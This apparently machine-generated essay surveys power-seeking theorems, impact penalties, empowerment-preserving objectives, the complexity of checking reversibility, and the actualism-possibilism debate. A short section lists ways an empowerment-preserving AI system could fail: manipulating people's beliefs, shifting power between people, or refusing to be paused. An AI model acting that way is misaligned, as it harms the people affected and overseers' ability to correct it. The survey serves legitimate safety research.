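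An optimal agent doesn't always seek POWER. In one counterexample, the agent can settle in any of three places if it goes north. If it goes north-east, it can settle in only two of them, but it gets there sooner. Going north gives it more POWER, $3/4$ against $2/3$, but is the better choice only if the place it can't reach by going north-east is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time.

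The philosopher David Thorstad objects to inferring that agents will pursue power from the fact that it is useful to them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he grants that money would help with many of his goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Showing that artificial agents threaten humanity would require showing that they are likely to pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish this. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds an important truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, and adds that this idea is more likely to predict behaviour if agents have a chance of near-absolute power.

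These are good reasons not to treat the theorems as forecasts. They are weaker answers to the objection to option-preserving agents, because these agents are designed to be rewarded for keeping options, and we don't need to infer that they will value them.

### Other people's options

One reply is to penalise gains too, as attainable utility preservation does. This two-sided penalty discourages the agent from seizing a resource that would let it score much higher than it could after doing nothing. But it limits only changes in the agent's own abilities. Suppose the note with the safe's code belongs to someone else, and the agent already knows the code. If the agent burns the note, its own best score for opening the safe stays at 1. The owner, who hasn't memorised the code, now has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing it, and the penalty doesn't include that loss.

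A more direct approach is to measure the other person's options. In *Be Considerate* (2021), agents consider the future welfare and agency of others, with an adjustable weight on their own interests. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines a person's power as their ability to attain a wide range of goals, given what they know about the AI's actions and how they expect other people to act. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) limits the harm an agent may do to the person in its care, and lets the agent pursue its own objective only within that limit.

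*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) lists several problems that could arise from an objective that preserves other people's power. An AI system might manipulate what people believe, take power from some people to give it to others, or sometimes refuse to be paused. A two-sided penalty on the system's own options was meant to prevent such refusals.

### Reading the note first

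In the safe example, suppose the only auxiliary goal is "the safe is open tomorrow", with a score of 1 for success. An agent that leaves the note alone can attain 1, because it can read the note and dial the code. Burning the note unread cuts the attainable score to 0.001. If the agent reads the note before burning it and remembers the code with probability $m$, the expected score is $m+0.001(1-m)$. At $m=0.99$, the agent loses about 0.01.

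These figures assume that the agent computes the best score from what it knows. The original formulas assume that it observes the whole state, including the correct code, in which case neither fire changes the score. Turner and colleagues discuss a similar problem with POWER, since some strategy would pick the winning lottery ticket. They solve it by averaging over the best strategies the agent knows about. For example, if a patient agent knows how to reach only three of five final states, its POWER falls from $5/6$ to $3/4$.

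Suppose the agent's only task is to keep warm tonight, which is worth 2, and let $\lambda$ be the weight of the change in score. Burning the note unread is worth $2-0.999\lambda$, and reading it first is worth $2-0.999(1-m)\lambda$. If the agent has any chance of remembering the code, it therefore prefers to read the note before burning it at any positive weight, even though its task doesn't involve the safe. With a 99 percent chance of remembering the code, it would give up the fire only if $\lambda$ were above about 200.

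The result also depends on the list of goals. If the list includes "the note is intact" as well, either fire reduces the score for that goal by a full point, and reading first no longer avoids most of the penalty.

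## Whether a plan can be checked against these criteria

An agent can use a criterion for lost options only if it can work out the result before acting. For the burnt note, a little arithmetic was enough. But a realistic plan may pass through thousands of states, and the agent has to know which options remain in each.

### Searching backward from an outcome

The basic method starts from the outcome the agent wants to protect. Suppose a hiker at a mountain hut needs water and wants to keep the option of climbing to the summit tomorrow. The map has six places.

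| Place | Where the hiker can go next |
|---|---|
| Hut | The ridge; the spring, by footpath; the spring or the gully, across a snowfield; the gully, by rope |
| Spring | The hut |
| Ridge | The hut; the summit |
| Summit | The ridge |
| Gully | The valley |
| Valley | Nowhere else |

Crossing the snowfield is one action with two possible results, because the hiker may slip into the gully.

Let $W_0$ be the set of states in which the outcome holds. Each round of the search adds the states from which some action is certain to lead into the set:

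$$W_{i+1}=W_i\cup\{s:\text{some action possible in } s \text{ leads only to states in } W_i\}.$$

The search ends when a round adds nothing. Here $W_0$ contains only the summit. The first round adds the ridge, the second the hut and the third the spring. The fourth adds nothing, so the gully and the valley stay outside the set.

The agent then works forward, listing every state its plan can reach, and checks that they are all in the set. Fetching water by the footpath passes because it takes the hiker only to the spring. Crossing the snowfield fails, even if the hiker rarely slips, because it may end in the gully. To protect several outcomes, the agent runs one backward search for each and requires the plan to stay inside every set.

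ATL is a logic for expressing what agents have a strategy to ensure. *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023) describes this kind of backward iteration as the standard way to evaluate ATL formulas when agents see the whole state.

If the last climb to the summit sometimes failed but the hiker could try again, the search would never add the ridge, because no single attempt is certain to succeed. The definition of ability that proceeds one action at a time failed for the woodcutter for the same reason. Strong reversal assumes that repeated attempts eventually succeed, so it needs a search that allows for retries.

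### Why the size of the model matters

With suitable bookkeeping, a computer needs to examine each state and each possible result of an action only once. Search time therefore grows in proportion to the size of the graph, but the graph may be enormous. A model with 40 yes-or-no facts has $2^{40}$ (about 1.1 trillion) states. At a million states per second, one search would take about 13 days, and with 60 facts it would take more than 36,000 years.

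Whether a check counts as easy depends on what we measure the required computation against. *Easy Yet Hard* makes this point about model checking, which means deciding whether a formula is true in a given model. The same problem falls into different complexity classes depending on how we represent the model and measure its size, and the class is often a poor guide to how much computation the problem takes in practice.

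Planning theorists measure a problem's difficulty relative to the length of its description, meaning the list of facts and actions, which is far shorter than the list of states. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues proved in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (2020) that, by this measure, deciding whether an agent can undo an action whose result is certain is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input, for instance with its square, though the time may grow exponentially. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class.

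*Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to actions with several possible outcomes. Checking for weak reversal is still PSPACE-complete. There may be exponentially many starting states, but a computer can check them one at a time and reuse the same memory. Checking for strong reversal is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case.

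The hardest version requires one strategy that strongly reverses the action from every starting state. Med and colleagues show that this version is at least as hard as EXPTIME and no harder than NEXPTIME, the class of problems for which a guessed solution can be checked in exponential time. A computer can check one proposed strategy in exponential time, but it can't try them all in that time because the number of possible strategies grows faster than exponentially. It also can't simply combine strategies for different starting states, because two ways back may pass through the same state, where the agent can't tell which starting state to return to.

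Some useful special cases take much less computation to check. Chrpa and colleagues consider actions that change only features whose values they require in advance. The same reverse plan works for such an action in every state exactly when some reverse plan involves only these required features. If a plan required or changed any other feature, then in some states it would be impossible to carry out or would leave that feature different from before. An agent can therefore check whether the same plan always undoes a truck's drive by searching the road map and ignoring the packages.

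Reversibility can also be checked for a general description of actions. "Load a package onto a truck", for example, covers one action for each package and truck, and "unload" reverses them all. Morak and colleagues show that reversibility is undecidable for such descriptions, meaning no program can answer correctly in every case. It is undecidable only because people may limit the question to states that satisfy an arbitrary formula of first-order logic. For a fixed set of objects, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory it needs may grow exponentially. If one reverse plan has to work in all states, the problem is only PSPACE-complete, because the result for one truck and one package holds for all of them.

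### An experiment on 35 planning domains

These classes describe the worst case, and typical cases may be easier. Daum, Torralba and colleagues tested this in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, using a method that doesn't list the states one by one. They turned the question of whether the agent can always undo an action into a planning problem with an uncertain start. The planner is given what the action has just changed but not the rest of the state. It must find a plan, possibly with observations and branches, that restores the earlier state whatever that state was. Extra variables record whether each fact was true before the action and whether it has the same value again.

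Their experiments used a slightly weaker test, which requires only that every fact that was true before becomes true again. This is enough in problems where no action or goal needs a fact to be false. They took four problems from each of 35 planning domains and up to 50 actions of each type, and limited each call to the planner to ten minutes and four gigabytes of memory.

| Result | Number of domains |
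|---|---|
| Every action has a simple one-step remedy, so no search is necessary | 9 |
| The planner found longer ways back | 4 |
| The planner proved that many actions have no guaranteed way back | 17 |
| The planner added little or nothing to the one-step test | 4 |
| The problem was too large for the planner to read | 1 |

The planner found most plans for undoing an action in under a second. The main exception was a satellite whose instrument loses its calibration when the agent switches it off and on again. To undo "switch off", the agent has to turn the satellite to a calibration target and then back to its original direction. That plan has 20 ordinary actions and 6 observations, and took over four minutes to find.

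In the cases the planner settled, an average of 93 facts outside the action itself were relevant, and the maximum was 485. Combinations of 93 facts give about $10^{28}$ states, so a check can be possible even when there are too many states to list. However, quick preliminary tests produced 99 percent of the negative results, and when those tests didn't apply, the full search rarely finished.

Some of the negative results were also too pessimistic. In one domain, the agent can undo every action in every state that can occur, but the planner reported many actions as irreversible because the test included impossible states.

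Daum and colleagues also checked 35 operations for managing virtual machines and disks in Amazon's cloud. An earlier tool had done this in 3 seconds, but it examined only some of the states and could wrongly classify an irreversible operation as reversible. It also relied on people to supply unstated conditions, for example that a stopped machine has no network address. The new method found such conditions automatically and took about 15 seconds.

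### Searching through what the agent may believe

If options require know-how, the search has to cover what the agent knows as well as the state of the world. Son and Baral (2001), in *Formalizing sensing actions*, give the example of a security door that opens when pushed if it is unlocked but jams permanently if it is locked. The agent can look to see whether the door is locked, or flip the lock, which locks an unlocked door and unlocks a locked one.

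A search through states of the door finds that the agent can open it by pushing if it is unlocked, or by flipping and then pushing if it is locked. An agent that doesn't know whether the door is locked can't use this result, so the search must go through sets of states that the agent considers possible. It starts from {open} and adds {unlocked}, then {locked}, and then {locked, unlocked}, because looking is certain to lead to one of the two sets already added. If the agent can't look, the search never adds {locked, unlocked}.

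Son and Baral calculate the cost. With $n$ facts there are $2^n$ states and $2^{2^n}$ sets of states, so the number of combinations of an actual state and a set is

$$2^n\times 2^{2^n}=2^{2^n+n}.$$

Five facts give 32 states but about 137 billion combinations. Son and Baral therefore propose approximations that record only whether the agent knows each fact to be true, knows it to be false, or doesn't know. This leaves $3^n$ possibilities for $n$ facts, or 243 for five. Any plan these approximations accept also works in the full model, but they may miss plans that work because they can't represent some kinds of knowledge, such as knowing that exactly one of two doors hides a treasure.

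Most of the possible sets may never arise. In the safe example, there are $2^{1000}$ sets of codes, but until the agent dials, it either knows the code or considers all thousand codes possible. So only 1,001 sets matter, and a search that works forward from the present situation would examine only those.

### ATL, memory and the undecidable case

ATL requires a separate strategy operator in front of each temporal operator. Its extension ATL\* allows one strategy to serve several temporal conditions at once. Suppose the hiker wants to visit both the summit and the valley. ATL can express that each is achievable, but the plan to do both needs a formula such as

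$$\langle\!\langle a\rangle\!\rangle(\mathsf F\,summit\wedge\mathsf F\,valley).$$

This formula also shows why memory matters in ATL\*. As with the match, a strategy without memory gives the same action every time the same state recurs, so at the ridge the hiker would either always climb or always descend. A hiker who remembers having been at the summit can climb the first time and descend the second.

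The table combines results from *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) and *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013), which adds strategies with limited memory.

| What the agents see | What they remember | ATL | ATL\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole state | Nothing | Polynomial time | Polynomial space |
| The whole state | Everything | Polynomial time | Double exponential time |
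| Part of the state | Nothing, or up to a fixed limit | $\Delta_2^P$ | Polynomial space |
| Part of the state | Everything, or any finite amount | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The class $\Delta_2^P$ contains problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it got instant answers to questions in NP, such as whether a set of constraints has a solution. In *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed Δ₂^P-complete*, Jamroga and Dix proved that model checking abilities under incomplete information is complete for this class, after first stating otherwise.

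The jump from polynomial time happens because a backward search picks an action for each state separately. At the security door it would pick "push" for one state and "flip" for the other, which is not a uniform strategy. The computer therefore has to consider whole strategies. With two actions and 40 distinguishable observations, there are again about a trillion strategies.

Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published a proof of the undecidable case in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. Others had cited the result for years from unpublished work. For any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, they construct a game in which two partners must avoid an error state forever. Each partner sees a different fact and remembers everything it has seen, while a third player can send the game down different branches.

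The branches stand for cells of the machine's tape. If one partner can't tell two neighbouring branches apart, it has to act the same way in both, which passes information from one cell to the next. The other partner links the next pair of branches in the same way. The partners can avoid the error state exactly when the machine never halts, and no program can decide for every machine whether it halts.

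This result does not rule out checks for an agent acting alone. If the model is finite, there are finitely many sets of states the agent could consider possible, so a search through them must end. The result applies to teams, such as two robots with different sensors that want to keep an option they can use only together. But Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) show in *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* that the problem becomes decidable for teams in hierarchical cases, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next.

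Model checking can be even harder for logics that keep track of commitments. Strategy Logic has variables for strategies, so a formula can mention one strategy several times. In *Reasoning about Strategies*, Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017) report that the complexity of model checking rises with each switch between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy", and that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds it. If a formula deals with only one goal at a time, the complexity is the same as for ATL\*.

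### What current tools handle

Galimullin and colleagues list MCMAS, MCK, STV and VITAMIN as tools that check strategic formulas. Researchers have used strategy logics to verify autonomous submarines, vehicles and manufacturing robots. Programmers handle large models by representing many states at once in compact diagrams, merging states that differ only in irrelevant ways, or limiting the number of steps. All four tools work on fixed models, so after a software update someone has to build and check a new model.

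Plans remain harder to check when the agent has only partial information. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that experiments confirm the theoretical difficulty. A faster search that assumes the agent sees the whole state can still help, because an agent that can't reach a goal with full information can't reliably reach it with less. Only the states that this search doesn't rule out need the slower test.

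A positive result is also easier to confirm than a negative one. If a tool reports that an option remains, it can supply a strategy for reaching it, which a second program can test. There is no equally simple way to confirm that no strategy exists, but some planners can now produce certificates that a goal is unreachable, which a separate program can check with a reasonable amount of computation.

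### Choices the search doesn't make

Someone has to choose which outcomes to protect. If the hiker lists only reaching the valley, a plan to cross the snowfield passes the check, because every place on the map leads to the valley. If the list includes keeping their boots clean, every route to water may fail. The search can't identify an outcome that nobody thought to include, but it can help revise the list by identifying outcomes that no plan could lose, which are harmless but useless to list, and outcomes that every plan for the task would lose, which force a choice between the outcome and the task.

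The hiker also has to decide whether to preserve a choice between the options or the possibility of doing them all. Separate searches are enough to check that the hiker can still choose between summit and valley. If the hiker wants to be able to visit both, the model can record which places the hiker has visited, which turns the joint goal into an ordinary state to search from. This avoids the more complex formula, but each option on the list can double the number of states, so ten options may make the graph about a thousand times larger.

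Whether an unfinished plan meets the criteria depends on how many of its continuations must preserve the agent's options. Suppose the hiker has planned the walk to the spring but nothing after it. The plan fails if every continuation must keep the summit available, because the hiker could later return to the hut and go down the rope. It passes if one good continuation is enough. The backward search uses this weaker standard, which suits an agent that will check each extension of the plan before carrying it out. The stricter standard suits a plan that someone else will finish without checking.

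Doing nothing often passes, too. If nothing changes unless the agent acts, then an agent that stays where it is keeps every option it had, including one it will never use. Inaction can fail only when the world moves by itself, as with the boat and the tide. The test therefore gives the hiker no reason to fetch water, and needs a task beside it. Let $safe$ be true in the states from which every protected outcome is achievable. The agent should look for a strategy that satisfies

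$$\langle\!\langle a\rangle\!\rangle\big(safe\ \mathsf U\ (safe\wedge task)\big),$$

where $\mathsf U$ means "until". This needs only one more backward search, which starts from the safe states where the task is complete and goes back only through safe states. For the hiker, it begins at the spring and reaches the hut by the footpath. It also yields the plan itself, so the agent doesn't have to propose plans and reject them one by one. If no such plan exists, the agent has to weigh the task against the options, and the search can't do that for it.

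### Before the plan or at every step

An agent can check a whole plan before it starts or check each action just before taking it. If the model is right, both checks detect the same losses, because a plan stays among the safe states exactly when each of its steps does. Checking in advance means covering every branch, including those that will never happen. An agent that checks as it goes only has to consider the next action, and it can use what it has learned so far.

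However, checking only the next action can leave the agent stuck. Suppose the footpath closes at noon and the hiker spends the morning on the ridge. Every step keeps the summit available, but when the hiker gets back to the hut, the only routes left to water are across the snowfield or down the rope, so the hiker can no longer complete the task safely. The hiker could have avoided this by searching, before setting out, for a safe way to complete the task, provided the model included the closing time.

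Reversibility needs no list of safe states and is well suited to checks at each step. Daum and colleagues mention a spacecraft control system that could take irreversible actions only to repair failures. An agent can also work out in advance how to return to earlier states and store those plans, which makes the check quick when it is needed.

It is sensible to check the whole plan first and again whenever an observation contradicts the model. Neither check helps if the model is wrong about the agent's own abilities and nothing reveals the error in time.

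Experiments would probably reveal more about whether such checks scale than further worst-case theorems would. It is already clear that no fast method works on some problems and that others with hundreds of facts take less than a second. The experiments would use models of real tasks, with agents that see only part of the state, and check whole plans against several protected options at once. They would measure how the running time grows as facts are added to each model and how often the check ends without a result. On models small enough to solve exactly, they could also measure how often an approximation wrongly reports an option as lost. Agents could check plans in very large models if the running time depends mainly on the facts that a plan touches, but if it depends on every fact in the model, they will have to rely on small models that leave out some of the options at stake.

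## Options the agent has but would not take

A backward search counts the summit as available to the hiker as long as some safe route leads there, even if the hiker is certain not to take it. Most criteria for lost options likewise depend on what the agent could do rather than what it will do. Whether this is right matters most for agents that can foresee their own failures, and philosophers have argued about such agents since the 1970s.

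### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example comes from Holly Smith (1978), and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed it in a 1986 paper. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor accepts and writes the review, the student gets an excellent job. If she declines, the student finds a weaker reviewer and gets a lesser job. If she accepts and never writes the review, the student gets no job. The professor can write the review, but if she accepts, she will freely put it off until it is too late.

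Let the three outcomes be worth 10, 5 and 0, and let $q$ be the probability that she writes the review if she accepts. Accepting is then worth $10q$, which is more than declining only if $q$ is above one half. The threshold rises with the harm that a broken promise does. If accepting and not writing is worth $-40$, accepting is better only when

$$10q-40(1-q)>5,\quad\text{that is, } q>0.9.$$

In the philosophers' version, $q$ is zero, although nothing prevents her from writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes two views of what she ought to do. Possibilism holds that an agent ought to perform an act if it belongs to the best series of acts the agent can perform over its life, so she ought to accept. Actualism holds that what she ought to do depends on what would actually follow, so she ought to decline. Proponents of the two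 views can agree about everything she is able to do but disagree about which of these abilities matter when comparing her options.

### The best argument and the hardest case for each view

The best argument for possibilism is that a bad character doesn't excuse someone from a duty. If actualism is right, the professor's disposition not to help the student is enough to free her from the duty to help. Possibilism also fits the plausible rule that someone who ought to both accept and write ought to accept.

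The hardest case for possibilism is a variant in which the student will commit suicide if the review never arrives. Possibilism still implies that the professor ought to accept, even if it is certain that she won't write the review. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional duty to accept, but also a conditional duty to decline, given that she won't write it. This reply leads to the right act, but only because the conditional duty depends on her future conduct, as actualists say it should.

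The best argument for actualism is that agents face the consequences of what they will actually do. Christopher Woodard describes a nervous flyer who would do best to buy a plane ticket and use it, but who won't board the plane. The fact that the flyer won't board seems clearly relevant to whether to buy the ticket.

The hardest case for actualism is a murderer who can refrain from killing anyone today and tomorrow. If he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow, but if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today.

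Jackson and Pargetter defended actualism but tried to avoid choosing between the two answers. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they separate how to evaluate options from which set of options to compare. On their view, the professor ought to decline if the options are accepting and declining, but she ought to accept and write if the options are whole courses of action. These duties conflict, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their argument that she can still do everything she ought. If she accepted and wrote, it would be true that she would write after accepting, so she would have no duty to decline. Their view requires them to reject the rule that someone who ought to do both of two things ought to do each of them. It also gives the professor little help when the student is waiting for an answer.

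### What the agent could do, would do and can secure

The dispute carries over directly to the formal criteria. Suppose the agent is in state $s$, and $P(o\mid s,\pi)$ is the probability that it brings about outcome $o$ by following strategy $\pi$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the strategy it will in fact follow, and let $\pi_i$ be the strategy it would follow if it now formed intention $i$. There are then three ways to measure how available $o$ is:

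$$\begin{aligned}
\text{What the agent could do:}\quad &\max_\pi P(o\mid s,\pi)\\
\text{What it would do:}\quad &P(o\mid s,\hat\pi)\\
\text{What it can secure now:}\quad &\max_i P(o\mid s,\pi_i)
\end{aligned}$$

Reachability, knowing how and attainable utility all depend on what the agent could do, whereas effective empowerment and any test that treats the agent's strategy as irrevocable depend on what it would do. In a deterministic world, a test based only on what the agent would do doesn't count the options it leaves unused, so the test can't detect their loss.

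The last position, securitism, is a compromise. *Probabilism*, by Cohen and Timmerman, explains that a course of action is securable for an agent if the agent can now form an intention that would lead it to carry out the whole course. For example, two professors are asked to write a review, and neither would write it if she accepted. The first would be making a deliberately false promise, but she would write the review if she decided today to do so. The second would accept sincerely and then lose heart, whatever she resolved today. Writing the review is therefore securable only for the first professor, so securitists hold that only the second may decline.

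This distinction is useful for a planning agent because the agent can correct the dishonest professor's fault while planning. Critics object that securitism still lets people avoid duties because of their future vices.

Another weakness of measuring only what an agent could do is that it ignores what the agent would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Andy, who can spend tonight playing video games or reading moral philosophy, and can give money to charity tomorrow in either case. He will give only if he reads tonight. Either evening can be part of a best possible series of acts, so possibilism permits him to play the games. A test of what Andy could do also fails to distinguish between the evenings.

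### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists and philosophers distinguish naive, sophisticated and resolute choice as three ways of planning when an agent's preferences will change. The economist Robert Strotz analysed the problem in 1955, Peter Hammond later contrasted naive with sophisticated choice, and the philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990.

To compare them, suppose the professor can also accept and arrange to work in the office of a colleague who won't let her leave until she has finished the review. This costs 1.

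| Choice today | Choices left tomorrow | Worth, as she sees it today |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | None | 5 |
| Accept | Write, or don't write | 10 if she writes, 0 if she doesn't |
| Accept and bind herself | Write | 9 |

Today she prefers writing to not writing, but tomorrow she will prefer not writing.

A naive agent starts on whichever plan looks best now, without considering whether it will carry the plan out. The naive professor accepts, intending to write, and then doesn't. A sophisticated agent predicts tomorrow's choice and then chooses the best act for today given that prediction. The sophisticated professor sees that simply accepting would be worth 0, so she binds herself. If she couldn't, she would decline. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and sticks to it tomorrow because it adopted that plan, even though its preferences have changed. The resolute professor accepts and writes.

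| Way of choosing | Choice today | Result | Plans that the agent regards as preserving the option of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accept | 0 | Accepting, with or without binding |
| Sophisticated | Accept and bind herself | 9 | Only accepting with binding |
| Resolute | Accept | 10 | Accepting, with or without binding |

The naive and resolute professors classify the plans the same way, but only the resolute one can rely on that classification. If the option to be preserved is instead a free choice between writing and not writing, only accepting without binding herself preserves it. The usual formal tests give the same result, since they treat both acts as available after she accepts. They therefore penalize the binding that the sophisticated professor needs to make sure the review gets written.

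Resolute choice gives the best result by the professor's preferences today, but it is hard to explain why she should follow a plan tomorrow if she would then prefer to drop it. A defender can answer that people who can do this don't have to pay for colleagues to guard them. However, only agents whose resolutions actually control their later acts have this advantage. A professor who wrongly believes she is resolute gets the same result as the naive professor.

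### When a shorter menu is better

A sophisticated agent removes its own options because it expects to misuse them. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, show that an agent can also have reason to remove an option it would never take. In their example, someone who is choosing a restaurant in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch but knows that a hamburger will be tempting at noon. They value a menu $A$ by

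$$U(A)=\max_{x\in A}\big[u(x)+v(x)\big]-\max_{y\in A}v(y).$$

Here $u$ measures how good a meal is when it is the only one available, and $v$ measures how tempting it is. At noon, the person chooses the meal with the highest $u+v$. Self-control lowers the person's utility by the difference in $v$ between the most tempting meal and the chosen one.

Suppose the vegetarian meal has $u=5$ and $v=0$, and the hamburger has $u=1$ and $v=3$.

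| Menu | What the person eats | Worth of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian meal only | Vegetarian meal | $5-0=5$ |
| Both | Vegetarian meal | $5-3=2$ |
| Hamburger only | Hamburger | $4-3=1$ |

Adding the hamburger lowers the menu's worth from 5 to 2, although the person doesn't eat it. This breaks Kreps's axiom that a menu is at least as good as any menu contained in it. If the hamburger's $v$ rises to 6, the person gives in and eats it, and the menu with both meals is worth 1.

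In place of that axiom, Gul and Pesendorfer assume set betweenness, which says that combining two menus gives a menu no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one:

$$A\succeq B\;\Rightarrow\;A\succeq A\cup B\succeq B.$$

The diner who was unsure whether they would be hungry or unwell violates set betweenness, because two menus worth 6 and 5 to them combined into one worth 7. So neither axiom suits an agent that is both tempted and unsure of its future tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that set betweenness also excludes plausible forms of temptation. For example, temptations may add up, so that a dieter can cope with either cake or crisps in the house but finds both worse than either alone. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that their model rules this out.

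It matters whether the agent expects to be tempted or to change its mind. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) discusses a Russian nobleman invented by Derek Parfit. At 20 he is a fervent leftist, but he knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent rightist. He can sign a contract now that will give \$50,000 of a later inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give the same amount to right-wing ones. At both ages he would rather make neither donation than make both, since they would cancel out. But at each age he prefers to make the donation available then, whatever he does at the other age, so he makes both.

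The young nobleman would prevent the later donation if he could, but the older man sincerely disagrees with him and isn't struggling with a craving. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that when preferences change, as in Strotz's model, removing an option is never a clear gain, because it leaves the later self worse off. In their own model preferences stay the same, so removing a temptation is a clear gain. An agent that keeps options open because it doesn't know what it will want should therefore be wary of binding itself against a change of mind, since such changes are its reason for keeping the options.

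### Predicting one's own free choices

Sophisticated choice requires agents to predict what they will freely do, and some philosophers think such prediction is incompatible with deciding. *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (Kapitan 1986) argues that people can deliberate about an act only if they presume that it is open to them. They must presume that they would do it if and only if they chose to, and that it isn't already settled whether they will. In one example, Nadia believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it, but that her dislike of the taste and her fear of a rash will cause her not to choose it, so she no longer regards it as open. Philosophers such as Richard Taylor conclude that deliberators must believe their choices are undetermined. Kapitan looks for a weaker presumption that determinists can accept.

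Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi give a related argument, which Levi puts as "deliberation crowds out prediction". A prediction that you will probably stay in bed is no reason to stay in bed or to get up, because your decision can make it false.

In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White accepts this argument but notes that it covers only the choice the agent is making now. Suppose you are deciding whether to phone your mother on Mother's Day. It would be best to call and be kind, but you know from experience that you will probably say something cruel once she is on the line. Because this prediction is about a later choice, it may justify sending an email instead.

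Berislav Marušić objects that how you speak to her is up to you, and that if you settle the question by looking at the evidence, you treat your own conduct as something that merely happens to you. White replies that you can accept full responsibility for what you will say and still recognise that no decision you make now will settle it.

However, White doesn't think the agent should simply maximise expected value in light of its predictions. Pierre, for example, is bad at keeping secrets. He expects to betray a friend's confidence eventually, so he does it now, when he can get a laugh out of it. White objects that Pierre uses his own failing as an opportunity. A reason for choosing the second-best course counts only if it doesn't conflict with the best one. Sparing your mother's feelings passes this test, because a kind call would spare them too. Pierre's laugh fails it, because he would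 have had to give up the laugh to stay loyal.

In the burnt note example, suppose the agent can either burn the note unread for warmth, which is worth about 2, or leave it alone. If it leaves the note and turns out to need the contents of the safe, it will make the effort to open the safe with probability $q$, so leaving the note is worth $3q$. If $q$ is one half, burning the note has the higher expected value, 2 against 1.5. Under White's rule, the agent's own laziness still can't justify burning it, because the only gain is the warmth, which a more diligent agent would have given up. But if the safe also holds savings that the agent expects to gamble away, protecting them could justify burning the note, because the best course would protect them as well.

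A lazy agent that follows the rule does worse on average than one that burns the note. But the rule is easier to accept when other people rely on the agent, because it stops the agent from destroying things on the grounds that it would have neglected them anyway.

White is less sure about Patty, who is trying to give up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet to save \$10 in case she fails. The rule permits this because saving money is compatible with giving up, and a test that favours preserving options would favour it too. But keeping the cigarettes makes her more likely to fail. White considers giving less weight to the cost of acts that support an agent's resolve, such as throwing the packet away, but leaves the question open.

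An agent's predictions about his future choices can also depend on what he is inclined to do now. Schwarz describes a procrastinator who can make a phone call now or play a computer game and leave the call to his future self. If he is about to call, he considers himself reliable and concludes that he may as well play first. If he is about to play, he concludes that he would never call later, so he had better call now. He therefore lacks the stable prediction that a sophisticated agent needs to start from.

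### Only decisions the agent can make now

Hedden proposes a stricter account of options. *Options as mentalia* (2026) notes that philosophers have written little about what makes something an option, and lists Hedden among the few exceptions. On Hedden's account, an option must meet three conditions:

- The agent is able to do it.
- The agent believes that it is able to do it.
- Any agent with the same beliefs and desires has the same option.

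Suppose Jane could wade across a fast creek but seriously doubts that she can. Crossing fails the second condition. Crossing would also fail the third if she had a double with the same beliefs and desires who couldn't cross. Hedden concludes that only decisions meet all three conditions, so an agent's options are the decisions it can make now.

To determine what an agent can decide, Hedden uses Michael Bratman's theory of deciding, on which people can decide to do something unless they believe the decision would fail. The professor believes she wouldn't carry out a decision to accept and write, so she can't make that decision. She can decide to accept or to decline, and she ought to decide to decline. This avoids the conflicting duties in Jackson and Pargetter's view, because there is only one set of options. Hedden adds that the professor may still deserve criticism for being weak-willed.

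On this account, a plan can't guarantee an agent's later choices. The professor can't choose today what she will do tomorrow, but she can consider which decisions she will be able to make then. An action forecloses a decision if it leaves her unable to make it. If she accepts, she may well be able to decide tomorrow to write, even though she can't decide that today. An agent that burns the note unread loses the decision to open the safe, because it will believe tomorrow that such a decision would almost certainly fail.

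Hedden also mentions views on which desires limit what people can decide. On one of them, someone with a deep enough aversion to murder can't decide to commit murder. If so, some actions that an agent would never take are not options for that agent.

This approach is weak as a test for lost options because it depends only on the agent's mind. If someone secretly welds the safe shut, the agent can still decide to open it, so by this test the agent has lost no options. Like the test for knowing how, it suits an agent checking its own plans better than an observer assessing damage.

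### What would settle the matter

Part of the disagreement is about facts. Researchers could record what an agent intends, then count how often it follows through with and without a binding arrangement. This would help them estimate $q$, tell whether the agent is resolute or naive, and identify which later acts it can secure by deciding now.

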